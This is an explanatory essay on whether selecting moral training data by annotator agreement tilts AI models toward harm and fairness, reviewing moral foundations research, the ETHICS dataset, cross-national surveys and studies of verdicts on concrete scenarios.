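# Does selecting moral training data by agreement favour harm and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity?

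## What are moral domains, and what does it mean to select moral data by agreement?

Developers who want an AI system to handle moral questions, or who want to test how it handles them, need human moral judgments. They usually pay people to read short scenarios and say whether somebody in them did wrong. People often disagree, and many developers discard the scenarios that split them. Moral psychologists report that nearly everyone counts harm and unfairness as moral matters, while disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity matter a lot to some people and hardly at all to others. If both observations hold, a developer with no political aim might end up teaching a morality of harm and fairness and little else, which looks liberal in American terms.

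Whether that happens depends on how psychologists divide up moral concerns, and on what exactly people agree about when a scenario survives.

### Moral foundations theory

A moral domain is a category of moral concern, such as harm or purity, used to sort moral judgments. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) traces its list of domains to a long argument over how many there are. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought there was one, justice. His critic Carol Gilligan added care. The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought justice and care still covered only the part of morality that secular Western societies have developed most fully. He proposed, based on research in Bhubaneswar, India, that people around the world talk about morality in three languages: autonomy (harm, rights, justice), community (duty, respect, loyalty) and divinity (purity, sanctity, sin).

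Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who had worked with Shweder, wanted to connect this anthropology to evolutionary biology. He and Craig Joseph, who studied how ideas of virtue vary between cultures, looked for concerns that appear in moral codes all over the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. They compared these concerns to taste receptors, because cuisines differ enormously but all have to please the same kind of tongue. They proposed their candidates in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and others then developed them into moral foundations theory, with five foundations.

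| Foundation | Group | Ancestral problem | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | Protecting children | A woman remarks aloud on how fat another woman looks |
| Fairness | Individualizing | Gaining from two-way partnerships | A boy jumps the queue because his friend works there |
| Loyalty | Binding | Forming cohesive coalitions | An ambassador, while abroad, jokes that his compatriots are stupid |
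| Authority | Binding | Getting on within hierarchies | An employee tries to undermine all her boss's ideas in front of others |
| Purity | Binding | Avoiding infectious disease | A morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body |

Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity) are called the binding foundations because they hold groups together. The violations in the table come from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of test scenarios that psychologists use. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* includes them among its sample scenarios. The researchers in that study had to change the ambassador from an American joking in Great Britain to a Pole joking in Germany. A loyalty example needs a group that the reader belongs to, which is one reason such examples are hard to reuse in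 other countries.

Graham and colleagues use "foundation" to mean something innate that upbringing then revises. A girl in a traditional Hindu household who bows to elders and guests from early childhood grows up with a quick sense of who deserves deference, while a girl in a secular American household starts with the same foundation but may never develop that sense. The theory describes what people moralize and leaves open who is right, so it doesn't by itself show that a model that ignores purity is worse. Some psychologists reject the idea of several foundations and hold that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm. If they are right, a harm-centred model would resemble people.

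Fairness covers two ideas that the original theory treated as one. One person may think a fair bonus is the same for the whole team, while another thinks it should depend on what each member contributed. *Culture and morality* (Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with the five-part scheme outside Western countries. In Iran, for instance, the questionnaire did not measure the same five things. Mohammad Atari and colleagues responded by proposing six foundations, replacing fairness with equality (equal shares for all) and proportionality (reward in proportion to contribution). The left tends to emphasise equality more, while proportionality has support nearly everywhere, and slightly more on the right.

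### How judgments become training data

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples, was built. For the short scenarios about everyday morality, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, passed a qualification test and then wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator's action is not clearly wrong. Other workers, known as annotators, then labelled each scenario again.

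A dataset normally needs one label per example, so its builders use label aggregation to combine several annotators' answers into one, usually by majority vote. Hendrycks and colleagues also applied an agreement filter, which kept a scenario only if enough annotators gave it the same label. They then took language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on the remaining scenarios, so that the models' answers moved towards the labels.

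One part of ETHICS, about how pleasant an experience is, makes it easy to see what a discarded example does to a model. The model gives each scenario s a score U(s). For a pair in which workers ranked s₁ above s₂, training tries to reduce the quantity

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the model scores s₁ further above s₂, and training works through such terms for all the pairs in the set. A pair that the filter removed has no term. Nothing at this stage pushes the model either way on it, so the model's answer there will depend on what it absorbed from ordinary text and on whatever carries over from the pairs that stayed.

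Hendrycks and colleagues intended ETHICS mainly as a test, and thought it too small to teach models moral knowledge reliably. The filter still matters in a test, because a model's score doesn't reflect how it would judge the scenarios that were removed. Some of the selection took place before anyone compared labels. The team asked for clear cases in its instructions, avoided topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual posts from the longer scenarios it collected from Reddit.

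### Why builders drop disputed examples

There are decent reasons to select data by agreement. An annotator may have misread the text or clicked the wrong button. The scenario may leave out a fact that decides the answer. For example, breaking into a building is wrong unless the narrator is a firefighter rescuing someone. Or the question may be a bad one. When annotators split for reasons like these, the majority label is unreliable, and training on it adds noise to what the model learns.

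*MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables and their morals, treated disagreement as a sign of poor questions and repaired them. It flagged every fable that drew two incorrect answers from its annotators, reviewed those fables by hand, and found 152 that needed at least one answer option replaced. It also rewrote morals that reflected outdated values, which went beyond repairing questions because someone had to decide which values were outdated.

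Other builders keep the disputed items and settle the disagreements. For *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of value dilemmas from daily life, two annotators judged whether each item was fit to use, and value experts decided the cases on which they differed. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) used a majority vote among three annotators on 100 dilemmas. It measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that they reached, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was only about 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable, but 0.92 on what would benefit the person described in the dilemma. The higher figure suggests that the annotators read the dilemmas carefully, so carelessness probably doesn't explain at least some of their disagreement about which action was preferable.

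People can disagree because of error, ambiguity or bad questions, but also because they hold different moral views. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) object that most work on classifying moral text hides these differences by aggregating labels into a single "ground truth". A builder cannot tell from the labels alone which of these causes produced a three-to-two split. The agreement filter removes both garbled scenarios and scenarios that a devout reader and a secular one understood but judged differently.

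### Three kinds of agreement

"People agree about harm" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion about agreement filters comes from mixing them up. The example of an employee who tries to undermine all her boss's ideas in front of others illustrates the difference.

Relevance agreement is agreement that a kind of consideration matters morally, for example that respect for authority has a bearing on right and wrong. Surveys of the moral foundations mostly measure this. In the standard questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or betrayed their group. They then accept or reject general statements. Hardly any of the items concern particular acts.

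Verdict agreement is agreement that a particular act is or is not wrong, such as whether an employee did wrong in a particular meeting. Filters like the one used for ETHICS use these verdicts, not people's general principles.

Category agreement is agreement about which foundation a text expresses. If a colleague complains online that the employee humiliated the boss in front of the whole team, one annotator might mark authority because they read the complaint as being about disrespect for a superior, while another marks care because they read it as being about cruelty. Text corpora labelled by foundation measure this kind of agreement. For the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Ren and colleagues use, 23 trained annotators marked the foundations they saw in 35,108 tweets and whether each tweet expressed the virtue or the vice. They did not have to say whether the people tweeting were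 right. The corpus predates the division of fairness and has a single label for it.

Any one of these can be present without the others. Someone who gives no weight to authority may still condemn the employee for humiliating a person, so the scenario can pass the filter with a clear majority for "wrong" even if half the annotators never considered authority. Two people who both value respect for superiors may disagree about whether this boss had earned it. And two annotators can both classify the complaint as one about authority while one of them approves of what the employee did.

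In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared annotators' agreement on moral verdicts with their agreement on the reasons for them. They selected 500 items from ETHICS and had three people from a pool of five judge each one. For three of the dataset's five parts, annotators also chose reasons from a fixed list. Agreement on the verdicts was 0.881. On the everyday-morality items, the overlap between the principles annotators chose was 0.420. Overlap is the number of principles two annotators share divided by the number that either of them chose.

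The gap is probably smaller than the difference between those two numbers. If one annotator ticks harm and another ticks both harm and disrespect, their answers overlap by only half, though they barely disagree, and the verdict figure covers all five parts of the benchmark. But agreement was also lower where annotators had to choose a single reason, at 0.727 on the items about justice and 0.632 on the items about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. In one item about excuses, a driver says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three annotators rejected the excuse, two because they considered it irrelevant to the duty and one for a different reason.

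The list of reasons annotators can choose from also matters. Machidon and colleagues gave them ten principles for the everyday items, including harm, justice, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respectfulness, but none for purity or obedience. Harm made up 41.3% of the annotators' choices. That share does not measure how much weight they give to harm in general, because the list was limited and the scenarios had already passed the ETHICS filter.

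### The hypothesis as a chain of four claims

With the kinds of agreement separated, the worry about agreement filters breaks down into four claims.

1. People agree more widely about some moral domains, namely care and fairness, than about loyalty, authority and purity.
2. An agreement filter therefore keeps a larger share of the examples that concern care and fairness.
3. A model that learns from the filtered examples gives those domains more weight.
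4. A morality weighted in this way leans liberal.

Each of them can be false even if the others are true. The wide agreement about care and fairness is mostly agreement that they are morally relevant, but a filter needs people to agree on verdicts about particular cases. Nearly everyone thinks that harm matters, yet people still disagree about mercy killing. Almost everyone would probably give the same verdict on the morgue worker and his pizza.

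The filter's effect also depends on the rater pool, the group from which a dataset's annotators are drawn. A pool of like-minded people may agree about purity as readily as about harm. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues collected data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Annotators in India later matched 93.9% of the labels on the everyday-morality test. That is high, but the filter had already removed disputed scenarios. Agreement that an act is not wrong also counts as agreement. If a secular pool sees nothing wrong in some sexual conduct that religious people condemn, the scenario stays in the dataset with the label "not wrong", and a model trained on it would learn a liberal view of purity. The hypothesis would then predict the outcome correctly, but the cause would be the label on a scenario the filter kept, rather than the removal of purity scenarios.

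The selected data's effect on a model is also uncertain. A model trained on few examples about purity might give purity less weight, or it might only become less accurate about it. It might also rely on the ordinary text it first learned from, in which people often condemn traitors and adulterers.

Graham, Haidt and the psychologist Brian Nosek reported in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) that liberals endorse care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorse all five more equally. A morality with only care and fairness resembles the liberal pattern. But conservatives also endorse care and fairness, and the political leaning of data labelled "fairness" would depend on whether it was mostly about proportionality or equality.

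It is also hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether selecting data by agreement shaped its moral priorities. A model might put care first because of the text it was first trained on, the people who wrote the scenarios, or later training in how to behave towards users. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the disputed examples and compare the two.

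## Are concerns about harm and fairness endorsed more widely than loyalty, authority and purity?

Most of the evidence that people agree more about care and fairness comes from questionnaires, which measure relevance agreement. Even there, "more widely endorsed" can mean that a foundation has a high average score, that people in one country give it similar scores (whether high or low), or that groups that disagree about much else, such as the left and the right, give it similar scores. An agreement filter responds to how similar people's judgments are, so a high average isn't enough by itself.

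Care is widely endorsed on all of these measures. Fairness is widely endorsed only under some definitions, and authority is endorsed much more widely than one would expect from the American research.

### The left and the right

The first of the four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* tests relevance fairly directly. The participants were 1,613 adults registered at Project Implicit, a research website. They rated how relevant 15 considerations, three for each foundation, were to their decisions about right and wrong, on a six-point scale from "never relevant" to "always relevant". One fairness item, for example, was about someone being denied their rights. Graham, Haidt and Nosek left out obviously partisan topics such as gun rights and gay rights, so that people would be less likely to answer the way they thought a liberal or a conservative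 should. They also added a sixteenth item, about whether someone believed in astrology, and excluded the 65 people who rated it as relevant.

The preference for harm and fairness was mainly a liberal one, so its size in a mixed sample depends on the proportion of liberals to conservatives. This sample had 902 liberals, 366 moderates and 264 conservatives, so an average over everyone in it would mostly reflect liberals.

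Graham, Haidt and Nosek described the ratings as people's theories about their own moral judgment, which may differ from how those people actually judge. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, was 0.70 for the purity items and 0.62 for the harm items but only 0.39 for authority, so the three authority items may not have measured a single concern. The other three studies used different methods (agreement with moral statements, how much money people would want to break a taboo, and the vocabulary of sermons) and found the same overall pattern.

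Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) tested whether the political difference holds up in other samples. For *Moral foundations and political orientation*, they pooled 89 samples with 33,804 people, and added 192,870 more who had filled in the standard questionnaire at YourMorals.org, the website that Haidt, Graham and their colleagues used to collect data. The basic difference held up, but it was larger among the YourMorals.org visitors than in the independent samples, partly because of the visitors' interest in politics. In a summary for SPSP, a society for personality and social psychologists, Kivikangas wrote that liberals and conservatives who care little about politics resemble each other more. Among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, the two sides didn't differ at all. Kivikangas also concluded that nearly all political groups agree that morality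 is above all about not harming others.

In *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, Castilla-Estévez (2026) repeated the analysis without American samples, using 46 studies with 96,851 people from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The effect sizes were similar to those of Kivikangas and colleagues. The correlation between a foundation's score and being on the political right was −0.15 for care, −0.24 for fairness, 0.28 for loyalty, 0.36 for purity and 0.39 for authority. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that people on the left score higher. The closer the correlation is to zero, the weaker the link between people's politics and how much they endorse the foundation.

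Care divides the left and the right least, as expected, but fairness divides them almost as much as loyalty does. The usual grouping, with care and fairness on one side and the binding foundations on the other, hides this because it is based only on which side scores higher. All five correlations are modest. Squaring them gives the share of the variation between people that is associated with politics, about 15% for authority and 2% for care.

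For care, the estimated correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.14 across samples, nearly as large as the average correlation, so the link is probably absent or reversed in some places. Castilla-Estévez found that the political gap over fairness was wider in more individualistic countries, and the gap over purity was narrower in more traditional ones. None of the cultural measures predicted the size of the gap for care or loyalty. According to Kivikangas, the political labels "left" and "right" bring out differences over harm and cheating, while "liberal" and "conservative" bring out differences over loyalty, authority and sanctity.

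A correlation with politics also doesn't measure how much people endorse a concern, because the left and the right could completely agree that it hardly matters.

### Nineteen nations

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports how strongly people endorse each foundation. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the societies that most participants in psychology experiments come from. The paper revises the theory, and Haidt and Graham, who had built it, were both among the authors. The team wrote a new questionnaire with six foundations and gave it, in the local language, to 3,902 people in 19 nations, not including the United States. They surveyed about 205 people in each nation and chose the samples to be balanced by age, gender and political orientation.

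The new questionnaire has no relevance ratings, because Atari and colleagues thought they made the scores less consistent and confused some researchers. Instead, people rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). One example is that caring for those who have suffered is an important virtue. The table below uses Atari and colleagues' national figures and weights every nation equally. Spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person's score lies from their nation's average.

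| Foundation | Average of national means | Lowest nation | Highest nation | Average spread within a nation | Correlation with cultural distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.96 | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Proportionality | 3.90 | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Authority | 3.78 | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Loyalty | 3.74 | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
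| Purity | 3.19 | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Equality | 3.00 | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 | 0.93 | 0.16 |

Care ranked first, but the results did not place harm and fairness together above loyalty, authority and purity, as the hypothesis requires. Authority and loyalty were close behind care, and one half of the old fairness foundation ranked last, below purity. In Mexico and Peru, both authority and loyalty scored higher than care. Care's lead over loyalty was widest in Ireland and New Zealand, both English-speaking. This matters for datasets like ETHICS, whose builders recruited English speakers from a few rich countries.

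Japan has the lowest mean on five of the six foundations. This seems more likely to reflect more cautious use of rating scales than less concern about nearly everything. Among the other nations, the gap between the highest and lowest mean is 0.73 for authority, 0.76 for both care and proportionality, 0.95 for equality, 1.20 for loyalty and 1.68 for purity. These nations differed no more about authority than about care, and the spread within nations was also about the same, so on these figures authority belongs with care as a widely shared concern.

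For purity, however, eight nations averaged below 3, the middle of the scale, while Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Nigeria averaged 3.8 or more.

The last column of the table uses an index of cultural distance from the United States, on which 0 means identical populations and 1 is the maximum. Fourteen of the 19 nations had a score on this index, including New Zealand at 0.053 and Egypt at 0.234. All six correlations are positive, so people in less Western countries tended to score higher on all six moral concerns, although the result for equality was not statistically significant after correcting for six tests. This pattern may partly reflect a greater readiness to agree with any statement. Purity's correlation is far larger than the others, though, and it might have been larger still if the index had covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which both scored high on purity.

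Religion may explain a good part of it. The average purity score was 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion, while the averages for care were 4.18, 4.03 and 3.72. Religious affiliation was associated with 46% of the variation between people in purity scores, about 23% for loyalty and authority, and only 8% for care. Among Muslims, the averages for care, loyalty, proportionality, authority and purity were all within a quarter of a point of each other. Secular and devout raters would probably differ a great deal over whether purity matters but only a little over whether care does, even if they lived in the same city.

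Atari and colleagues also examined which foundations go together, meaning that people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. In American data, care and equality formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality formed another. Ireland and New Zealand showed much the same split. In Peru, equality went with purity. In the other 16 nations, all six foundations formed a single cluster. With only about 205 people per nation, the analysis might have missed a weak split. Still, the idea that people choose between a morality of care and fairness and one that also binds groups together seems to describe English-speaking countries better than most others.

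### Equality is not a consensus value, or not this kind of equality

Atari and colleagues divided fairness because critics had complained that the theory ignored concern about inequality, and because earlier research had shown that beliefs about equal shares and beliefs about merit are separable. If both reflected a single concern, people's scores on one would strongly predict their scores on the other. But the average correlation across the 19 nations was only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium, where the two were almost unrelated, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

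Taken at face value, equality is the least agreed-upon of the six foundations. It has the lowest average in the table and the largest spread within nations, and in 16 of the 19 nations no other foundation had a larger spread. Proportionality, by contrast, has the second-highest average and the smallest spread.

But the statements behind the equality score are quite demanding. Four of the six are about money or income, including claims that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount and that society would have fewer problems if incomes were equal. Another is that people working towards a common goal should share the rewards equally even if some worked harder. A person can believe strongly in equal treatment and still reject all of these.

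The larger pool of statements that Atari and colleagues first tested on 494 Americans and 346 Indians shows how much this matters. A statement that equal pay for everyone would make the world better averaged 2.43 in the United States and 3.40 in India. The statement that everyone should have equal opportunities averaged 4.30 and 4.26, as high as typical care statements. Dividing a reward equally between children and free access to basic services such as health care were also popular in both countries. None of these popular statements reached the final questionnaire.

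Psychologists who want to measure how people differ have little use for a statement that nearly everyone endorses, whereas an agreement filter would favour it. Atari and colleagues considered discarding items whose answers bunched at one end of the scale. They later dropped the equal-opportunity item after looking at its distribution of answers, its phrasing and its overlap with other items. They kept care items with high averages, so they did not consistently exclude widely endorsed items. Even so, the final equality score probably understates how much people agree about equality in the broader sense.

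The same trial casts some doubt on the older findings about "fairness". Among the Americans, scores on the original fairness questions had a correlation of 0.47 with being upset by income inequality, 0.42 with support for equal opportunities, and 0.02 with the view that people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute. So in the United States the original questions measured something close to equality and hardly measured proportionality. In India the scores were only weakly related to either. The Americans still had a high average score for fairness, 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.70 for care. This is most likely because the questions were about things like unequal treatment and the denial of rights, which people object to more readily than to unequal incomes.

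Whether people widely agree about fairness therefore depends on the kind of fairness. People in many countries endorse proportionality, or reward for contribution. Americans and Indians, at least, also endorse equal opportunity. Support for equal incomes is much weaker and more divided. Because proportionality leans slightly to the right, a dataset that kept widely shared ideas of fairness would not obviously lean left.

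### Does a score mean the same thing in every country?

All of these comparisons assume that a 4 in Egypt means the same as a 4 in Ireland. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. The usual way to test it is to model each answer x to a given item as

x = τ + λη + ε,

where η is the strength of a person's underlying concern, say for purity, and ε is noise. The loading λ is how steeply answers rise as the concern gets stronger. The intercept τ is the answer one would expect from a person whose concern is at the zero point of the scale, which researchers usually set at the average of some group.

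Suppose an Egyptian and a Swiss person are equally concerned about purity in general, but chastity is commonly expected where the Egyptian lives and considered old-fashioned where the Swiss person lives. The Egyptian will agree more with a statement praising chastity, so in the model that item has a higher intercept (τ) in Egypt. If many purity items behave like this, Egypt's average on purity will be higher even if Egyptians aren't more concerned about purity overall. To compare national averages properly, the items must first group into the same foundations in every country, and their loadings and intercepts must also be at least roughly equal.

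The original questionnaire did badly on this test. Atari and colleagues acknowledge an earlier analysis of its 20-item version in 27 countries, in which the researchers concluded that the scores did not support meaningful comparisons between countries. The five-foundation model failed before they could compare intercepts. In all of the first nine countries they tried, including the United States, Germany, India and Kenya, it gave at least one correlation between foundations above 1, which is impossible. That usually means a model has more separate foundations than the answers can support. The participants were students, the samples were fairly small and everyone saw the items in the same order, so the way the survey was run may explain some of the failure.

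In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave a Dutch translation of the 20-item questionnaire to 1,496 students and could not recover the five foundations either, so the problem isn't limited to distant cultures. The questionnaire also failed even a weak form of measurement invariance between men and women.

The newer questionnaire was meant to address this. Atari and colleagues tried out items in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China before the 19-nation study. They report that the same six-part structure held in all 19 nations. To compare intercepts, they used a method that searches for a solution in which a few parameters differ a lot and most barely differ. They considered the result acceptable if no more than 25% of a foundation's parameters differed. The loadings were nearly all equal. The share of intercepts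 that differed was 5.3% for care, 11.4% for proportionality, 16.7% for authority, 21.9% for equality, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity.

Five foundations passed, though loyalty only narrowly, and purity failed. Each foundation has 114 intercepts (six items in 19 nations), so about 45 of the purity intercepts differed. Atari and colleagues attribute most of these differences to Argentina and Chile, but by their own count those two nations account for ten. Without them, roughly a third of the intercepts would still differ, well over the threshold.

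The reply is a real improvement, though the evidence for it is weaker than a list of passed tests suggests. The researchers chose the final 36 items using the same 19-nation data on which they then reported how well the structure fitted, which tends to make the fit look better than it is. Even with that advantage, a common index of fit was 0.896 when they fitted the structure to all the nations together, below the 0.95 that researchers often ask for. Independent checks are still under way. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026), published in March 2026, sets out a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people, including a test of invariance.

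The care result is the most reliable on who agrees about what, because its national averages are close together and its items work almost identically across countries. The authority result is also reasonably reliable, which is some evidence against the view that authority is a parochial concern. The purity result is less reliable. Differences in how people read the items are unlikely to explain all of the gap between Egypt (4.19) and New Zealand (2.58), but the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The same is true of purity's correlation of 0.43 with cultural distance.

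### How much of the gap comes from the questions?

Measurement invariance lets researchers compare a foundation's scores across countries. It doesn't justify comparing care scores with purity scores within a country, because each foundation has its own items and some statements are easier to agree with than others.

The six care statements in the new questionnaire all express the general idea that compassion is a virtue and that one should comfort people who suffer. They omit what the helper would have to give up, who the sufferer is, and whether the sufferer brought it on themselves. In the American trial their average scores ranged from 3.96 to 4.21, and probably few people would want to describe themselves as indifferent to suffering.

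The six purity statements are much more demanding. Someone who agreed with all of them would value chastity, admire people who stay virgins until marriage, feel uneasy about an acquaintance with a harmless sexual fetish, believe the body should be treated as a temple, prefer natural medicines to chemically identical artificial ones, and be upset by foul language. A person could strongly object to desecrating graves or insulting the dead and still get a low purity score.

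The loadings suggest that the purity score is mostly about sex. In the 19-nation data, the chastity and virginity items had loadings of 0.84 and 0.79 on purity. The natural-medicine item had a loading of 0.25, and the body-as-temple item had 0.21 and was more closely related to authority. The original pool also had more general statements, such as that nature is sacred and that it is upsetting when people think nothing is sacred, but the final version left them out. Including them would probably have raised purity's average and made its differences between nations smaller, although that is a guess.

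Atari and colleagues tested a care item in the United States and India stating that violence is acceptable in some circumstances, so that agreement counted against care. Americans averaged 2.60 and Indians 2.79, both near the middle of the scale, and the spread among Americans, 1.26, was the largest for any care item. People who were nearly unanimous about compassion were divided when a statement introduced something that can compete with it. Atari and colleagues dropped the item after the first round.

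The rest of the questionnaire fits this explanation fairly well. The authority items are mostly general and pleasant, for example that we all need to learn from our elders, and authority scores nearly as high as care. The proportionality items are general too. Equality and purity, which have the lowest averages, are the foundations whose items call for specific and contestable things, such as equal incomes and premarital virginity. If this explanation is right, much of the ranking in the table reflects how the psychologists wrote the items.

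The wording of the items probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The items in the 2009 study shared one format and avoided controversial topics, and liberals still rated loyalty, authority and purity as less relevant than harm and fairness. However, "denied his or her rights" already implies wrongdoing, which makes it hard to rate as irrelevant. Wording alone also can't explain why Muslims and people without a religion are about a point and a half apart on purity but less than half a point apart on care, since both groups answered the same items. At least part of that gap must reflect different values, even if only about sex. A better comparison would pair a general statement about care with a general statement about sanctity, and a specific rule about harm with a specific rule about sex. The published scores don't allow that comparison, because a person who agreed completely with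 all six care statements would get the same score whether they approved of hitting a burglar or condemned it.

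## Do people who agree that harm and fairness matter also agree about particular cases?

An agreement filter acts on verdicts about particular cases, and the evidence about those verdicts is more mixed than the evidence from questionnaires. Some researchers have found that people on the left and right rank concrete wrongs almost identically. Others have found that people from the same part of one city give opposite answers about the same case, involving a dead dog. The findings depend a lot on which cases the researchers picked and whom they asked.

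### Offensive acts that hurt nobody

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, wanted to know whether people condemn acts that have no victim. They wrote five stories that were meant to offend without anyone getting hurt:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave every week.
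- A family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

Interviewers read the stories to 180 adults in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the richer south. In each city, 30 were university students and 30 were poorer adults with less schooling. After each story, the interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing it would bother the listener, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. They also described one country where people often do this and another where they never do, and asked whether one of the two had a bad custom. The table gives the average percentage over the five stories.

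| Group | Called the act a little or very wrong | Wanted the actor stopped or punished | Said one country had a bad custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer adults | 91 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 63 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer adults | 78 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 59 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poorer adults | 85 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 40 | 19 | 14 |

On punishment, the two classes differ by 32 percentage points on average, while the cities differ by at most 8 when each city's two classes are combined. The split over the dog was widest in Philadelphia, where 80% of the poorer adults wanted the family stopped or punished, compared with 10% of the students. The interviewers found both groups in the same part of the city, the poorer adults outside a McDonald's and the students on the University of Pennsylvania campus.

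Class overlapped with race and religion in Philadelphia, where all the poorer participants were Black and most were Baptists, while all the students were White. In Porto Alegre everyone was White and the classes still differed widely, so race can't explain the whole gap. The groups were also small.

In a later summary of his research, Haidt wrote that classes within a nation differed much more than Brazil and the United States did. That holds for the adults, but less clearly for the 180 children, aged 10 to 12, who heard four stories each. Among the children, the widest gap between cities was within Brazil. Those in Recife wanted the person who did the act stopped or punished 91% of the time, compared with about half the time in both Porto Alegre and Philadelphia.

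The first column of the table matters most for datasets, because annotators usually answer a question like "is this wrong?". The poorer adults in Recife were close to unanimous, so an agreement filter applied to their answers would keep most of these stories and label them "wrong". The Philadelphia students called the acts perfectly OK 60% of the time, which makes them look more divided, but they may have been nearly unanimous about individual stories. If a dataset builder pooled the answers of both Philadelphia groups, the raters would probably disagree about many of the stories.

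The Philadelphia Board of Education refused to let the researchers read the kissing story, a purity example, to children in its public schools, so those children had no chance to agree or disagree about it. The researchers substituted a story about a boy who makes himself vomit so he can eat more sweets.

### The left and the right rank wrongs in much the same order

Five strange stories are a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole moral domain. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, used 74 scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, the source of the morgue worker example. The polling firm YouGov showed them in pairs to 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States. For each of six pairs, respondents picked the act they thought was more wrong or said the two were about the same. In one pair, a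 man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another man punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

From these choices Blumenau and Lauderdale estimated a severity α for every scenario. In their model, the log-odds that people call scenario j worse than scenario k depend on the difference αⱼ − αₖ, much as chess ratings predict a result from the difference between two players. They then divided each severity into two parts,

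αⱼ = μ + νⱼ,

where μ is the average for the foundation that the act violates and νⱼ is whatever is particular to that act.

The severities were nearly the same for left-leaning and right-leaning respondents, with a correlation of 0.94 in the UK and 0.91 in the US. In the US, the correlation was 0.82 between strong liberals and strong conservatives, and 0.95 between Biden and Trump voters. The lowest correlation, 0.63, was between the strong left and strong right in the UK, but that estimate is imprecise because the two groups together made up only 4.5% of respondents there.

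Respondents of every political leaning judged the care, fairness and purity scenarios worse on average than the loyalty and authority ones. Political leaning was not detectably related to the weight people gave purity, and was hardly related to the weight they gave fairness. The fairness scenarios arguably concern proportionality more than equality, which may be why they didn't divide people. But liberals also objected to degrading acts about as much as conservatives did, even though purity is the foundation on which American liberals and conservatives are supposed to differ most.

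Blumenau and Lauderdale tested whether the pairwise format explained this by having 2,321 Americans compare pairs of items from the standard moral foundations questionnaire. The familiar political divide reappeared. The correlation was only 0.37 between left and right, and 0.05 between strong liberals and strong conservatives.

Two main reasons have been proposed for why questionnaires and concrete scenarios give different results. First, a questionnaire item about lack of respect for authority leaves people to supply their own example, so one person may imagine a child being rude to a parent and another a soldier refusing an order. Second, people describing their own moral principles may choose a description that suits their politics. A concrete scenario makes both less likely.

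Some of the contrast is probably statistical, though. Suppose that an item's score on each side of politics is c + d, where c is common to both sides and d is particular to one. If the d parts are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the two sides is

Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(d)).

The scenarios ranged from trivial to very serious, whereas the questionnaire items were much closer together in importance. That makes Var(c) larger for the scenarios, which would raise the correlation even if the left and the right disagreed as much as before. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated political differences were also smaller for every foundation except loyalty. But the larger variance does mean that the drop from 0.91 to 0.37 exaggerates how much disagreement disappears when people judge real cases.

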